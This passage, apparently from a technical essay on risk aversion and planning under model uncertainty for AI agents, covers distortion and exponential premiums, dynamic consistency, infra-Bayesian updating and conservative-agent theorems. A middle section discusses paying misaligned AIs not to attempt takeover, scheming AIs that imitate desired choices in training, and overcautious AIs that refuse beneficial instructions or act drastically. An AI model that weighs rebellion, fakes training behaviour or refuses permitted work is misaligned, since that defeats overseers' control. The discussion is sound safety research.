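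A convex f produces risk aversion because it lies below the diagonal between its fixed endpoints, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. An uncertain slice of the payoff therefore gets a weight smaller than its probability, while a certain slice keeps its full weight. The agent's utility for money is still linear, so its risk aversion comes entirely from how it weights probabilities.

A distortion function that lies below the diagonal is enough for weak risk aversion, which means preferring a gamble's average payment for certain to the gamble itself. Strong risk aversion also requires disliking every change that spreads payments out without altering their average. Côté and colleagues note that the two coincide under expected utility but can differ under dual utility.

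Suppose f(0.25) = 0.125, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(0.75) = 0.625. An even chance of 0 or 2 is then worth 2 · 0.5 = 1. A gamble paying 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability has the same average and less spread, but it is worth only 0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75. The agent never prefers either gamble to receiving its average for certain, yet it prefers the gamble with more spread. A convex f rules this out, so a designer who wants consistent caution should require f to be convex.

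### From dual utility to a premium

Suppose an insurer that follows dual utility sells cover against a loss X of at most M. It sets aside M and expects to keep M − X. The probability that it keeps more than t is the probability that X is below M − t. Writing s for M − t, the value of what it keeps is

∫ f(1 − S(s)) ds, for s from 0 to M

Now define g(u) = 1 − f(1 − u). The value becomes

M − ∫ g(S(s)) ds

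and the premium that brings the insurer back to M is ∫ g(S(s)) ds. This is the distortion premium that the actuary Shaun Wang introduced in the 1990s. A convex f gives a concave g, so an insurer that discounts its chances of gain must also exaggerate its chances of loss.

When f(p) = p², the agent's dual value for an action is the average of the worse result from two models drawn at random from its belief. This is because the probability that both models give more than t is G(t)². With a power of k instead of 2, the dual value is the average of the worst of k draws. An agent that can sample from its belief could estimate this value without sorting all its models.

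### Three other distortions

The proportional hazard transform raises the probability of exceeding each level to a power ρ between 0 and 1:

g(u) = u^ρ

The name comes from survival analysis, where the operation multiplies the hazard rate by ρ. A lower hazard rate makes a loss that has reached a given level less likely to stop there, so large losses become more likely.

Wang (2000), in *A class of distortion operators for pricing financial and insurance risks*, proposed an alternative, now known as the Wang transform:

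g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula converts a probability to a position on the normal curve, shifts it by λ and converts it back. If the loss is normally distributed, the shift adds λ standard deviations to its average and doesn't change the spread. The standard-deviation principle is therefore a special case of the transform, and its absurdities don't arise as long as the normal assumption holds. Wang also recovered the Black–Scholes formula for option prices by applying the transform to a stock.

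CVaR is a distortion too. At level a, it uses

g(u) = min(u/a, 1)

which multiplies small probabilities by 1/a until they reach one.

The four distortions can weight a 10% risk the same but rarer risks very differently. In the table, their parameters make a 10% probability count as about 19%.

| Distortion | Parameter | Multiplier at 1 in 1,000 | Multiplier at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of two draws | power 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
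| CVaR | a = 0.526 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wang transform | λ = 0.4 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Proportional hazard | ρ = 0.72 | 6.9 | 48 |

A designer who tunes an agent on moderately likely failures would not notice the difference. Of these four, the proportional hazard transform offers the most protection against underestimating rare disasters, but far-fetched models also skew it most easily. Under all four, unlike under the strict worst-case rule, a model's weight approaches zero as its probability does.

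### A distortion as a bounded worst case

Risk theorists call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions. A larger loss never has a lower price, adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the price, multiplying the loss by a positive factor multiplies the price by the same factor, and the price of two losses combined is never more than the sum of their separate prices. A distortion premium always meets the first three conditions, and it meets the fourth if g is concave.

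Any coherent distortion is also a worst case over a limited set of beliefs. Suppose an opponent may reweight the agent's models, but may not give any group of models more total weight than g allows for the agent's belief in that group:

Q(group) ≤ g(b(group))

The lowest average value that the opponent can force is exactly the distorted value.

This follows from ranking the models from worst to best for a given action. For every k, the distorted weights place a total of g(b) on the worst k models, where b is the agent's total belief in those models. No opponent who obeys the caps can place more weight on them, so none can force a lower average. The distorted weights also obey the caps. Because g is concave, a model farther from the worst adds less weight than it would at the bottom of the ranking, so a group scattered through the ranking never gets more than its cap.

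For ten equally likely models and g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², the cap is 0.19 for one model, 0.36 for two and 0.51 for three. The weights from worst to best are 0.19, 0.17, 0.15 and so on down to 0.01. Lobo and colleagues' result for CVaR is the case in which each group's weight is at most 1/a times the belief in that group.

A distortion function builds the credal set from the agent's own belief, and so determines the set's size, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms leave open. But the agent has to trust its belief enough to use it as the centre, and a model with zero probability under that belief still has zero probability after distortion, because g(0) = 0.

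In the exponential principle, the opponent is limited by a relative-entropy penalty instead of caps, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe. The penalty for a given change in the probabilities does not grow with the stakes. When the possible losses are small, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing the probabilities much. When they are huge, the penalty is trivial by comparison, and the opponent can go almost all the way to the worst case. A distortion's caps, by contrast, are the same at every scale.

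### The weight on the bad model as a dial

In the ten-model example, the tenth model is the worst for both B and C. A distortion therefore affects the choice only through w, the weight it puts on that model. The three actions have these values:

B: 20 − 60w

C: 14 − 8w

A: 10

The agent takes B if w is below about 0.115, C from there to 0.5, and A above 0.5. Its belief in the tenth model is 0.1, so it switches from B to C once it raises that weight by about 15%, and from C to A once the weight exceeds five times its belief.

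With f(p) = p², the weight is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. B is then worth 8.6, C is worth 12.48, and the agent takes C. An agent that uses the worst of three to six draws also takes C, but with seven draws it switches to A. Under the Wang transform, C is the best action for λ from about 0.08 to 1.28. Under the proportional hazard transform, C is best for ρ from about 0.94 down to 0.30.

The choice is also fairly robust to errors in belief. Using the worse of two draws, the agent takes C whenever its probability for the tenth model is between about 6% and 29%. In this example, being somewhat cautious matters much more than which distortion the agent uses. This would not hold if the bad model had a probability of one in a million, where the multipliers in the last table differ by a factor of 25.

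Under the exponential principle, the weight on a possible loss depends on the size of the loss. With r at 0.014, the premium for B's possible loss of 60 corresponds to a weight of 0.147, and the premium for C's possible loss of 8 corresponds to a weight of only 0.105. If all the stakes are ten times larger, the weights become 0.73 for B and 0.17 for C. The agent takes C in both cases, but its attitude toward B changes from mild suspicion to something close to the worst-case rule.

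### Larger stakes and many risks

*Risk Measures and Theories of Choice* (Tsanakas and Desli, 2003) argued that the exponential and distortion principles have complementary faults. The table shows this pattern for the example loss, giving each formula's price per 100 of possible loss. The formulas all start at a price of 19.

| Situation | Expected-value | Standard-deviation | Exponential | Distortion |
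|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss of 100 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| One loss of 10 | 19 | 19 | 10.7 | 19 |
| One loss of 1,000 | 19 | 19 | 83.6 | 19 |
| 100 independent losses of 100 | 19 | 10.9 | 19 | 11.7 |
| 100 losses of 100 that occur together | 19 | 19 | 98.4 | 19 |

As stakes grow, the exponential price approaches the worst-case loss, while the distortion price grows in proportion to the stakes. Either behavior can be a fault. An insurer can absorb a loss of 1,000 less easily than a loss of 10, but at equal probability the distortion price is the same fraction of each loss. Under the exponential principle, insuring a large enough loss costs nearly its full amount even when the loss is unlikely.

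When an insurer adds independent risks, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, and the distortion price per risk falls toward the average loss of 10. The exponential price per risk stays the same, so an insurer that used it would charge the hundred-thousandth customer the same extra amount as the first, although that customer hardly adds to its risk per policy.

Luan proved that these differences are general. In his family of formulas, only the plain average and the exponential principle price a set of independent risks at the sum of their separate prices. Only distortions do so for comonotonic risks, meaning risks where a worse case for one is never a better case for another. The plain average, which is also a distortion, is the only formula that does both.

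These theorems matter to a developer that runs many copies of an agent, because each copy evaluates only its own actions while the developer cares about the total. Suppose each of 100 copies faces an independent 10% chance of losing 100. Under the distortion principle, the copies together treat the risk as equivalent to a certain loss of 1,900. Applying the same principle to the total gives about 1,170, so the copies are too cautious by the developer's own standard. If the copies used the exponential principle, their separate valuations would add up to the valuation of the total, because the risks are independent.

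The result reverses when the risk is an error in a world model that all the copies share. If there is a 10% chance of an error that would make every copy lose 100 at once, copies that use a distortion principle price the total correctly at 1,900. The individual prices of copies that use the exponential principle also add up to 1,900, but the exponential price of the total is about 9,840, so together they take far too much risk. To correct this, each copy would have to multiply r by the number of copies running, which it may not know.

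The distortion principle therefore seems the better choice for uncertainty about a world model. Copies usually share their candidate models, and a single agent that repeats an action also repeats the model's mistake until it notices. The argument is weaker if the copies take different actions that fail under different models, since their risks then partly offset each other. Wang's pricing theory similarly ties λ to systematic risk, the part that moves with the whole market and that pooling can't remove. An agent could likewise apply a large λ to disagreement between its models and little or none to randomness within each one.

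Dual utility has an awkward consequence when an agent can choose how far to commit. Suppose it can take a share of B's result and the remaining share of A's. The dual value of the mixture is linear in the share, so an agent with f(p) = p² takes either all of B or none of it. Here it takes none, since B is worth 8.6 and A is worth 10. An exponential agent with r = 0.014 takes about 70% of B. Where partial commitment is possible, taking a partial share seems the more sensible response to a promising action with a dangerous tail.

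Tsanakas and Desli proposed combining the principles by applying the exponential formula to distorted probabilities. If g(0.1) is 0.19 and r is 0.001, the price per 100 of possible loss is 19.1 for a loss of 10, 28 for a loss of 1,000 and 83 for a loss of 10,000. The agent is cautious about small stakes and more cautious about large ones. This requires a second parameter, r, which someone has to set in the agent's units of value.

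### Paying AIs not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill put the exponential utility function to a different use in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose that AI companies train their systems to value resources, such as money and computing power, at a diminishing rate. Their ideal is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−α · w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including its expected future payments. Their running example sets α at 0.01. This is the function behind the exponential premium, so such an AI has the same attitude to a gamble whether it is rich or poor.

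The purpose of making an AI risk-averse is to let small payments deter it from rebelling. Suppose a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, believes it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources. If it is risk-neutral, its developers would have to offer it more than half of those resources to keep it cooperative, and it would have little reason to believe them. If it instead has diminishing returns, with utility that never exceeds 1 however much it wins, an offer worth about $394 is enough, provided it believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

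A dual agent and an exponential agent can make the same choice in a single test. A dual agent with f(p) = p² values an even chance of $100 at $25, and an exponential agent with α = 0.01 values it at $38, so both prefer $40 for sure. If the choice is between 40 cents for sure and an even chance of $1, the dual agent still takes the sure payment, but the exponential agent values the gamble at just under 50 cents and accepts it.

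At the other extreme, an even chance of $100 million is worth $25 million to the dual agent and only about $69 to the exponential one. The dual agent would therefore be a poor candidate for Thornley and MacAskill's deal. With the probabilities above, it would refuse any payment below 96% of what a successful rebellion would bring, compared with 98% for a risk-neutral agent. It discounts a gamble by the same fraction whatever the stakes, so its caution makes little difference when the prize is astronomical and the payment is almost as uncertain as the rebellion.

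Forethought also prefers the exponential function because an AI is harder to argue out of it. Suppose the choice between $40 and an even chance of $100 comes up 100 times, with independent results. A dual agent that considers all 100 choices together values the gambles at about $4,720 and the sure payments at $4,000, so it would rather gamble every time. Many copies of it, each facing one choice, could likewise agree to gamble. The exponential agent values the 100 gambles at $3,799, so it still takes the sure payments.

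The right α lies within a broad range. At 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and deterring it would take about $3.94 million instead of $394. Too high an α is also dangerous, because above about 0.07 the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

None of this settles what attitude an AI should take toward uncertainty in its world model when it acts for someone else. The proposed AI still maximizes expected utility, with a curved utility function over its own resources, and it treats uncertainty about its model the same way it treats known probabilities. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader who may be cautious with personal savings but whose bonus scheme rewards nearly risk-neutral trades with the fund's money. A user could similarly structure the AI's pay to produce whatever risk attitude the user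 wants.

The separation breaks down if the AI cares directly about the results of its work. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI with the same exponential utility wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with this attitude toward human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added risk, or do something drastic to prevent one, so Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine the utility function with unconstrained welfare maximisation. Exponential utility causes the same problem when an insurer uses it to price a very large loss.

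They also accept that payments will not deter an AI that is nearly certain it would win. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that deterring weaker systems could remove the warning a failed rebellion would give. The reply was that an AI could provide similar evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, without the damage. That works only if the AI trusts the offer and is actually cautious.

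The main objection is that an AI could learn to be cautious about small sums but stay ambitious about enormous ones. Developers can train it on gambles worth hundreds or thousands of dollars, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. A scheming AI, which behaves well in training to protect other goals, could also imitate the desired choices. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately, since developers can use a formula to work out which gamble the AI should pick. They suggest training with prizes under $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000, but acknowledge that a huge gap remains between the largest test and a real opportunity for takeover.

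Early experiments are mildly encouraging. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes under several training methods. Thornley worked on both the proposal and the experiment. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also produced caution in situations outside the training data, using Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the amount of training text mattered most. It is still unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation.

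Larger commercial models already become more cautious as stakes rise, but much less steeply than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured what share of expected value models would give up to avoid risk. As stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, that share increased from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

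Neither theory fits the four models whose caution grew with the stakes. A dual agent would give up the same percentage of a gamble's expected value at every scale to avoid the risk. An exponential agent with α at 0.01 would give up about 5% on an even chance of $20 or nothing, and almost everything on an even chance of $20 million or nothing. A developer who tested one of these four models only with small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones, though the model would still be far less cautious than an AI that prefers a modest salary to an even chance at the universe.

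## Theorems about planning over many steps

An agent usually takes a series of actions and learns something after each one, so it applies its risk attitude repeatedly to a belief that keeps changing. An insurer, by contrast, sets a premium once, before anything happens. A rule that gives sensible answers for a single choice can give contradictory answers when applied repeatedly.

### Working backwards from the end

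Dynamic programming is the standard method for finding the best plan over many steps. The method starts at the last step, where the agent only has to compare immediate rewards, and records how much each state is worth at that point. It then moves back one step at a time to the start, comparing actions at each step by their immediate reward plus the recorded worth of the states they lead to. With ten actions, twenty steps and 1,000 states, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, but working backwards takes only 200,000 evaluations.

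If the task has no last step, the worth of a state appears on both sides of an equation, known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

P gives the probability of reaching each next state s′, r is the reward, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The agent can follow the resulting plan knowing only its current state.

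Dynamic programming relies on the fact that the average over all possible outcomes equals the average of the averages the agent would calculate after its next observation. A plan that is best from every later state is therefore also best from the start. Many risk measures can't be broken down by step in this way.

### A plan the agent drops

Suppose an agent has four equally likely models and ranks actions by CVaR at 0.5, their mean value over the worst half of its belief. Before it chooses between X and Y, it will learn whether the true model is one of models 1 and 2 or one of models 3 and 4.

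| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 100 | 100 |

Before the agent learns anything, models 1 and 2 make up the worst half for both options. X scores 11.5 and Y scores 4, so the agent plans to take X. It then learns that the true model is 1 or 2. The worst half of its new belief is a single model, so X now scores 3 and Y still scores 4, and the agent switches to Y.

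The news only removed two models in which the choice made no difference; it did not make model 1 any more likely relative to model 2. Yet a good result in model 2 can no longer compensate for a poor one in model 1, as it could before the news.

This agent lacks dynamic consistency, which means that after learning more, it may no longer want to carry out the plan it made beforehand. It risks the sure loss discussed in the section on axioms, and it may also waste money preparing for X. Its stated plan is also a poor guide to its behaviour, so a person who approved the plan would get different behaviour from the agent.

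The other rules don't reverse their choices here. The expectation rule picks X at both times, and the strict worst-case rule picks Y at both times. The entropic risk measure is also consistent, because models 3 and 4 add the same amount to both exponential averages and so don't affect the comparison. It picks X at both times if β is between about −0.69 and 0, and Y at both times if β is lower.

### Which rules allow step-by-step planning

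Benyamine and colleagues worked out which risk measures satisfy a Bellman equation when the transition probabilities are uncertain. For a given plan, their version of the equation is

V(s) = ρ( Σ P(s′ | s) · [r(s, s′) + γ · V(s′)] )

where P is now random, because the agent does not know which model is true, and ρ is the risk measure applied across models. They considered two situations. The unknown model may be fixed, like the weight of a robot's arm, or the environment may redraw it independently at every step.

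The main theorem covers every risk measure that depends only on the distribution of values, is monotonic (as Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms also require), and doesn't give everything the same score. If the model is fixed, the equation holds in general only for the worst case and the best case. If the environment redraws the model at each step, the equation also holds for the expectation. It fails either way for CVaR, value at risk and the entropic risk measure.

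The proof uses a small problem in which the agent has no choices to make. It moves left with probability Z and right with probability 1 − Z, and receives X on the left or Y on the right. All three quantities are uncertain and independent. Calculating the value of the start in one go must give the same answer as calculating it step by step:

ρ(γ · [Z · X + (1 − Z) · Y]) = ρ(γ · [Z · ρ(X) + (1 − Z) · ρ(Y)])

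If Z is certain to be 1, the equation implies that shrinking all the stakes by some factor shrinks the score by the same factor. The entropic risk measure fails this condition because it becomes less cautious as stakes shrink. Discounting shrinks future stakes, so the measure is less cautious about them.

If Z is one half, the equation implies that the score of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their scores. CVaR lacks this property. A quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a CVaR of 0.25 at level 0.5, but the sum of two independent quantities of this kind has a CVaR of about 0.67 rather than 0.5, because they are rarely both bad at once. The same two faults occur in insurance, in the exponential and distortion premiums.

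A known theorem about additive measures then narrows the possibilities to mixtures of entropic risk measures with different parameters. The scaling condition leaves only mixtures of the minimum, the mean and the maximum. Setting Y to zero shows that the score of a product of independent, non-negative quantities must equal the product of their scores, which rules out mixing two or more of these three. For example, an equal mixture of the minimum and the mean gives each of the two evenly spread quantities a score of 1/4, but gives their product 1/8 instead of 1/16.

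Benyamine and colleagues also give a shorter argument for measures that change only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. Scaling and additivity imply that the average of many independent copies of a quantity has the same score as one copy. With enough copies, that average is almost certainly close to the mean, so the score must be the mean. The argument doesn't apply to the minimum, because even a tiny probability of a bad outcome can change it a lot.

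The expectation satisfies all these conditions, yet it fails when the model is fixed. Benyamine and colleagues show this with an agent that earns 1 for each step it spends in a starting state. It stays there with an unknown probability p, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and earns nothing after leaving. The discount factor is one half. For a known p, the agent's total is 1/(1 − p/2), and averaging this over p gives

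2 log 2 ≈ 1.386

The step-by-step formula multiplies the average chance of staying, one half, by the average value of the starting state:

1 + ½ · ½ · 2 log 2 = 1 + (log 2)/2 ≈ 1.347

This is too low because the agent is more likely to stay when p is high, and a high p also makes its future better. If the environment redrew p at every step, staying would reveal nothing about the future, and both methods would give 4/3.

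### Making belief part of the state

The calculation for a fixed p goes wrong because the state leaves out what the agent has learned. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the state includes the agent's current belief and its physical situation. After the agent has stayed once, its average estimate of p rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected value of its position rises to 8 log 2 − 4, or about 1.545. Working backwards from there gives 1 + ¼ · 1.545, which is the correct 1.386. The theorem therefore shows that an agent cannot plan correctly for a fixed unknown model while ignoring what it will learn, which is not an objection to the expectation rule itself.

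Planning with beliefs also lets an agent put a value on information. In the ten-model example from the first section, an agent that could test for the tenth model would take B if the test ruled that model out and A if it did not. Its average result would be 19 instead of 14, so the test is worth 5 under the expectation rule. Under the strict worst-case rule the test is worth nothing, because the agent's lowest result is 10 with or without it. Under CVaR at 0.5 the test is worth 5.6, more than under the expectation rule. Complete caution can therefore lead an agent to give up useful evidence, a drawback that does not show up in a single choice between actions.

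Planning is difficult because the agent could come to hold so many different beliefs. If an agent tracks its evidence by counting transitions, and has ten combinations of state and action that can each lead to two next states, it could have as many as 5 × 10²¹ different tallies after 100 steps. Benyamine and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Le Tallec that even with just two fixed, equally likely models, finding the plan with the best average is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In practice, agents that use the expectation rule have to approximate.

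### Remembering a threshold

An agent that uses CVaR can avoid the reversal either by sticking to X after the news or by planning Y from the start. One way to stick to X uses another formula for CVaR at level a:

CVaR(a) = max over ξ of { ξ − (1/a) · average of max(ξ − V, 0) }

The formula penalises results below the threshold ξ in proportion to their shortfall. The agent chooses ξ and the plan together at the start, then keeps ξ fixed and minimises the average shortfall. Because this objective is an average, dynamic programming works again, provided the state also includes the reward collected so far.

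In the four-model example, a threshold of 20 gives X its original score of 11.5. After the news, X falls short of the threshold by either 17 or 0, an average of 8.5, while Y always falls short by 16, so the agent sticks with X.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to an agent whose state includes its belief about the model. The resulting policy is averse to both chance and model uncertainty, because CVaR is applied to the full distribution of returns. A designer who wants caution only about model error would need a different objective.

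A fixed threshold can also make caution disappear when it seems most needed. If early losses leave every remaining option below the threshold, the agent compares them only by their averages and becomes risk-neutral. If every remaining option is certain to finish above the threshold, the formula scores them all equally. Tracking the current CVaR level instead of the reward collected does not reliably avoid this problem. Benyamine and colleagues note that it works for evaluating a fixed plan but can fail when the agent searches for the best one.

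### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure applies the same attitude again at every step:

ρ(r₀ + γ · ρ(r₁ + γ · ρ(r₂ + …)))

The agent values each later situation the way it will when it gets there, so it never plans anything it will later reject. In the example, an agent using nested CVaR at 0.5 first scores X at 3 if model 1 or 2 is true, and at 100 otherwise. It then takes the worse half of these two scores, which is 3. Y scores 4, so the agent plans Y and carries it out. Compared with X, Y raises the lowest result from 3 to 4 but lowers the average from 55.75 to 52.

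Caution compounds when it is applied at every step. If ten yes-or-no observations each split the remaining models evenly, nested CVaR at 0.5 depends only on the worst of 1,024 models. A designer could use a milder level at each step, such as about 0.93, so that ten steps would at most double any model's weight, as a single application at 0.5 does. But the designer would need to know the number of observations in advance, and an agent that checks its sensors more often would become more cautious for no good reason.

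The score also depends on when information arrives. X scores 11.5 if the agent learns the true model all at once and 3 if the agent learns it in two stages, even though the possible results and their probabilities are the same. The theorem doesn't apply to nested measures because they depend on more than the distribution of final results.

The entropic risk measure is an exception when there is no discounting, because applying it at every observation gives the same answer as applying it once. For this reason, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik used it for uncertainty about models in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020). They inferred that the agent's policy need not depend on history, but the later theorem, which Petrik coauthored, undercuts that inference. Consistency under successive observations isn't enough for a Bellman equation over physical states, since discounting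 changes how much is at stake at each step and the same fixed model governs every step. An agent that can learn which model is true also has an obvious reason to use its history.

### Rectangular sets

An agent that follows the worst-case rule can also reverse its preferences over time when it uses a credal set instead of a bare list of outcomes. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) assume that the agent follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point in time and ignores possibilities its evidence has ruled out. They show that, under some technical conditions, its preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

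A set of probability distributions is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' probabilities for what follows. An imaginary opponent can then choose the worst distribution separately at each step without leaving the set, so working backwards from the last step gives the same answer as choosing the whole plan at the start.

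An agent can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this may add beliefs it has good reason to reject. Epstein and Schneider show this with Ellsberg's urn and the announcement about yellow, which led to a sure loss in the section on axioms. Suppose the agent puts the share of black balls between 1/6 and 1/2. With its original set, it values the bet on black or yellow at 2/3 and the bet on red or yellow at 1/2, but it prefers the second bet if it learns that the ball isn't yellow.

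If the agent replaces the original set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, its first preference changes and the reversal disappears. The bet on black or yellow is now worth 4/9, less than the 1/2 for red or yellow. The agent becomes consistent but loses its knowledge that the chance of red is one third, because the enlarged set allows anything from 20% to about 56%.

The required set also depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent first learned whether the ball is red, its original set would already be rectangular. A designer therefore has to anticipate what the agent will observe and when.

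Epstein and Schneider consider rectangular sets natural when the agent is uncertain about each step separately. An example is a random walk in which the chance of moving up lies in a known range but may change from step to step. They also distinguish the models an agent believes possible from the set of models it uses to make decisions. A set enlarged to make it rectangular can therefore be used for planning without being meant to describe the world, though the implausible models in it still affect the agent's decisions.

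The worst-case half of Benyamine and colleagues' theorem depends on a similar condition. Their class of problems has a product structure, in which the transition probabilities in one state are independent of those in another. The set of models must also be convex, meaning that it includes blends of its members. A short list of candidate models generally has neither property.

Suppose an agent has ten models of a route with ten bridges. Exactly one bridge is closed, a different one in each model, and the detour adds 10 to the loss. The route loses exactly 10 under every model. If the agent uses a product structure, which lets each bridge be open or closed independently of the others, the worst case has all ten closed, and the agent plans for a loss of 100. It also does not infer from the first closed bridge that the others are open. This structure makes worst-case planning fast, but it leaves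 out connections between parts of the world that make learning useful.

Related restrictions apply to other forms of caution. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, derive a condition similar to rectangularity for Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth rule. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove that under a standard monotonicity condition, preferences built up step by step always have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome does not change the agent's aversion to unknown odds. A designer who wants an agent to grow bolder as its position improves would have to give up either the monotonicity condition or the step-by-step construction.

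### Carrying forward the value of ruled-out branches

Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's work on AI alignment, keeps the worst-case rule but changes how the agent learns. Each hypothesis is a set of possibilities, so it can specify some features of the world and leave others open. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor argues that agents need such hypotheses because the world contains the agent and is too complex for the agent to model exactly.

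Diffractor explains the update with a coin example. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments, and it has no probabilities for them. In the first, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

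Saying "tails" after tails is clearly best, so the plans worth comparing differ only in what the agent says after heads. Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Saying "heads" after heads and "tails" after tails earns an average of 1 and 0.25. The worst-case rule therefore favours always saying "tails". But if the agent sees heads and considers only what can still happen, each answer has a worst case of 0, so the rule no longer favours "tails". A bonus of 0.1 for saying "heads" would then make the agent switch, although the original plan would still be better overall.

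The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the average in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts to the possible earnings after heads restores the original comparison, so the agent still says "tails".

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the rule for a finite set of outcomes. Each member of a hypothesis consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a return f at

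λ · E[f] + b, with the average taken under μ

The agent uses the lowest such value in the set. When it observes an event L, it keeps only the part of μ that fits L and adds the value of the rest to the offset:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f))

Here L is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and μ(…) is the average under μ. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 is worth 1. In the coin example, both environments end up with a scale of 1, but the first has an offset of 0.5 and the second an offset of 0. If each hypothesis has only one member and the agent averages over hypotheses with ordinary probabilities, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

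The same method repairs the CVaR reversal. The imaginary opponent behind CVaR at 0.5 can give each of the four models at most half the total weight. After the agent learns that the truth is model 1 or 2, any weight on models 3 and 4 still adds an offset of 100 times that weight to the score. The opponent therefore avoids those models and must split its weight equally between models 1 and 2. X still scores 11.5 and Y still scores 4. If the agent discarded the offset and renormalised each distribution, the opponent could put all the weight on model 1, which is how the reversal arose.

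This consistency requires the agent to care about events that can no longer happen. If the payoff under models 3 and 4 had been 3.5 instead of 100, the same agent would have planned Y, which would have scored 3.5 against 3.25 for X, and would take Y after the news. Its evidence and options at that point would be the same in both cases. Epstein and Schneider exclude such behaviour by assumption. This behaviour makes an agent harder to check, since an overseer would need to know its original plan and the branches it avoided. It also makes the choice depend on which moment counts as the beginning.

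Still, this seems a smaller drawback than the extreme caution that nested measures and enlarged rectangular sets can produce, at least when the designer can specify the starting point and the original credal set is sensible. Computation is a more serious obstacle, because the agent has to know what it would have earned in every branch it has ruled out. Aryal and colleagues' implementation handles only problems in which the state doesn't change. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a more tractable case, in which a credal set specifies the possible transitions from each state. With geometric discounting, such problems have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but the uncertainty has to be expressible one step at a time.

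## Theorems about safety: what pessimism guarantees and what it costs

An agent with consistent plans can still cause a disaster if its models are wrong. Theorems about safety and learning therefore compare what the agent does with what is best or safe in the true environment, which the agent doesn't know. The best-known safety results use a version of the worst-case rule that ignores the least probable models.

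### An agent that plans for the worst of its likely models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent meant to avoid failures its designers did not foresee. The agent starts with a countable list of candidate models, gives each a positive probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Before each action, the agent ranks its models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds a parameter β, which is unrelated to the β of the entropic risk measure. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case value across these models. If the models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, the agent keeps one model when β is 0.5, three when β is 0.95 and all four when β is 0.995. When β is near 0, the agent uses only its most probable model instead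 of averaging over all of them.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own plan. It lets the mentor choose the action if

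X > Y + Z

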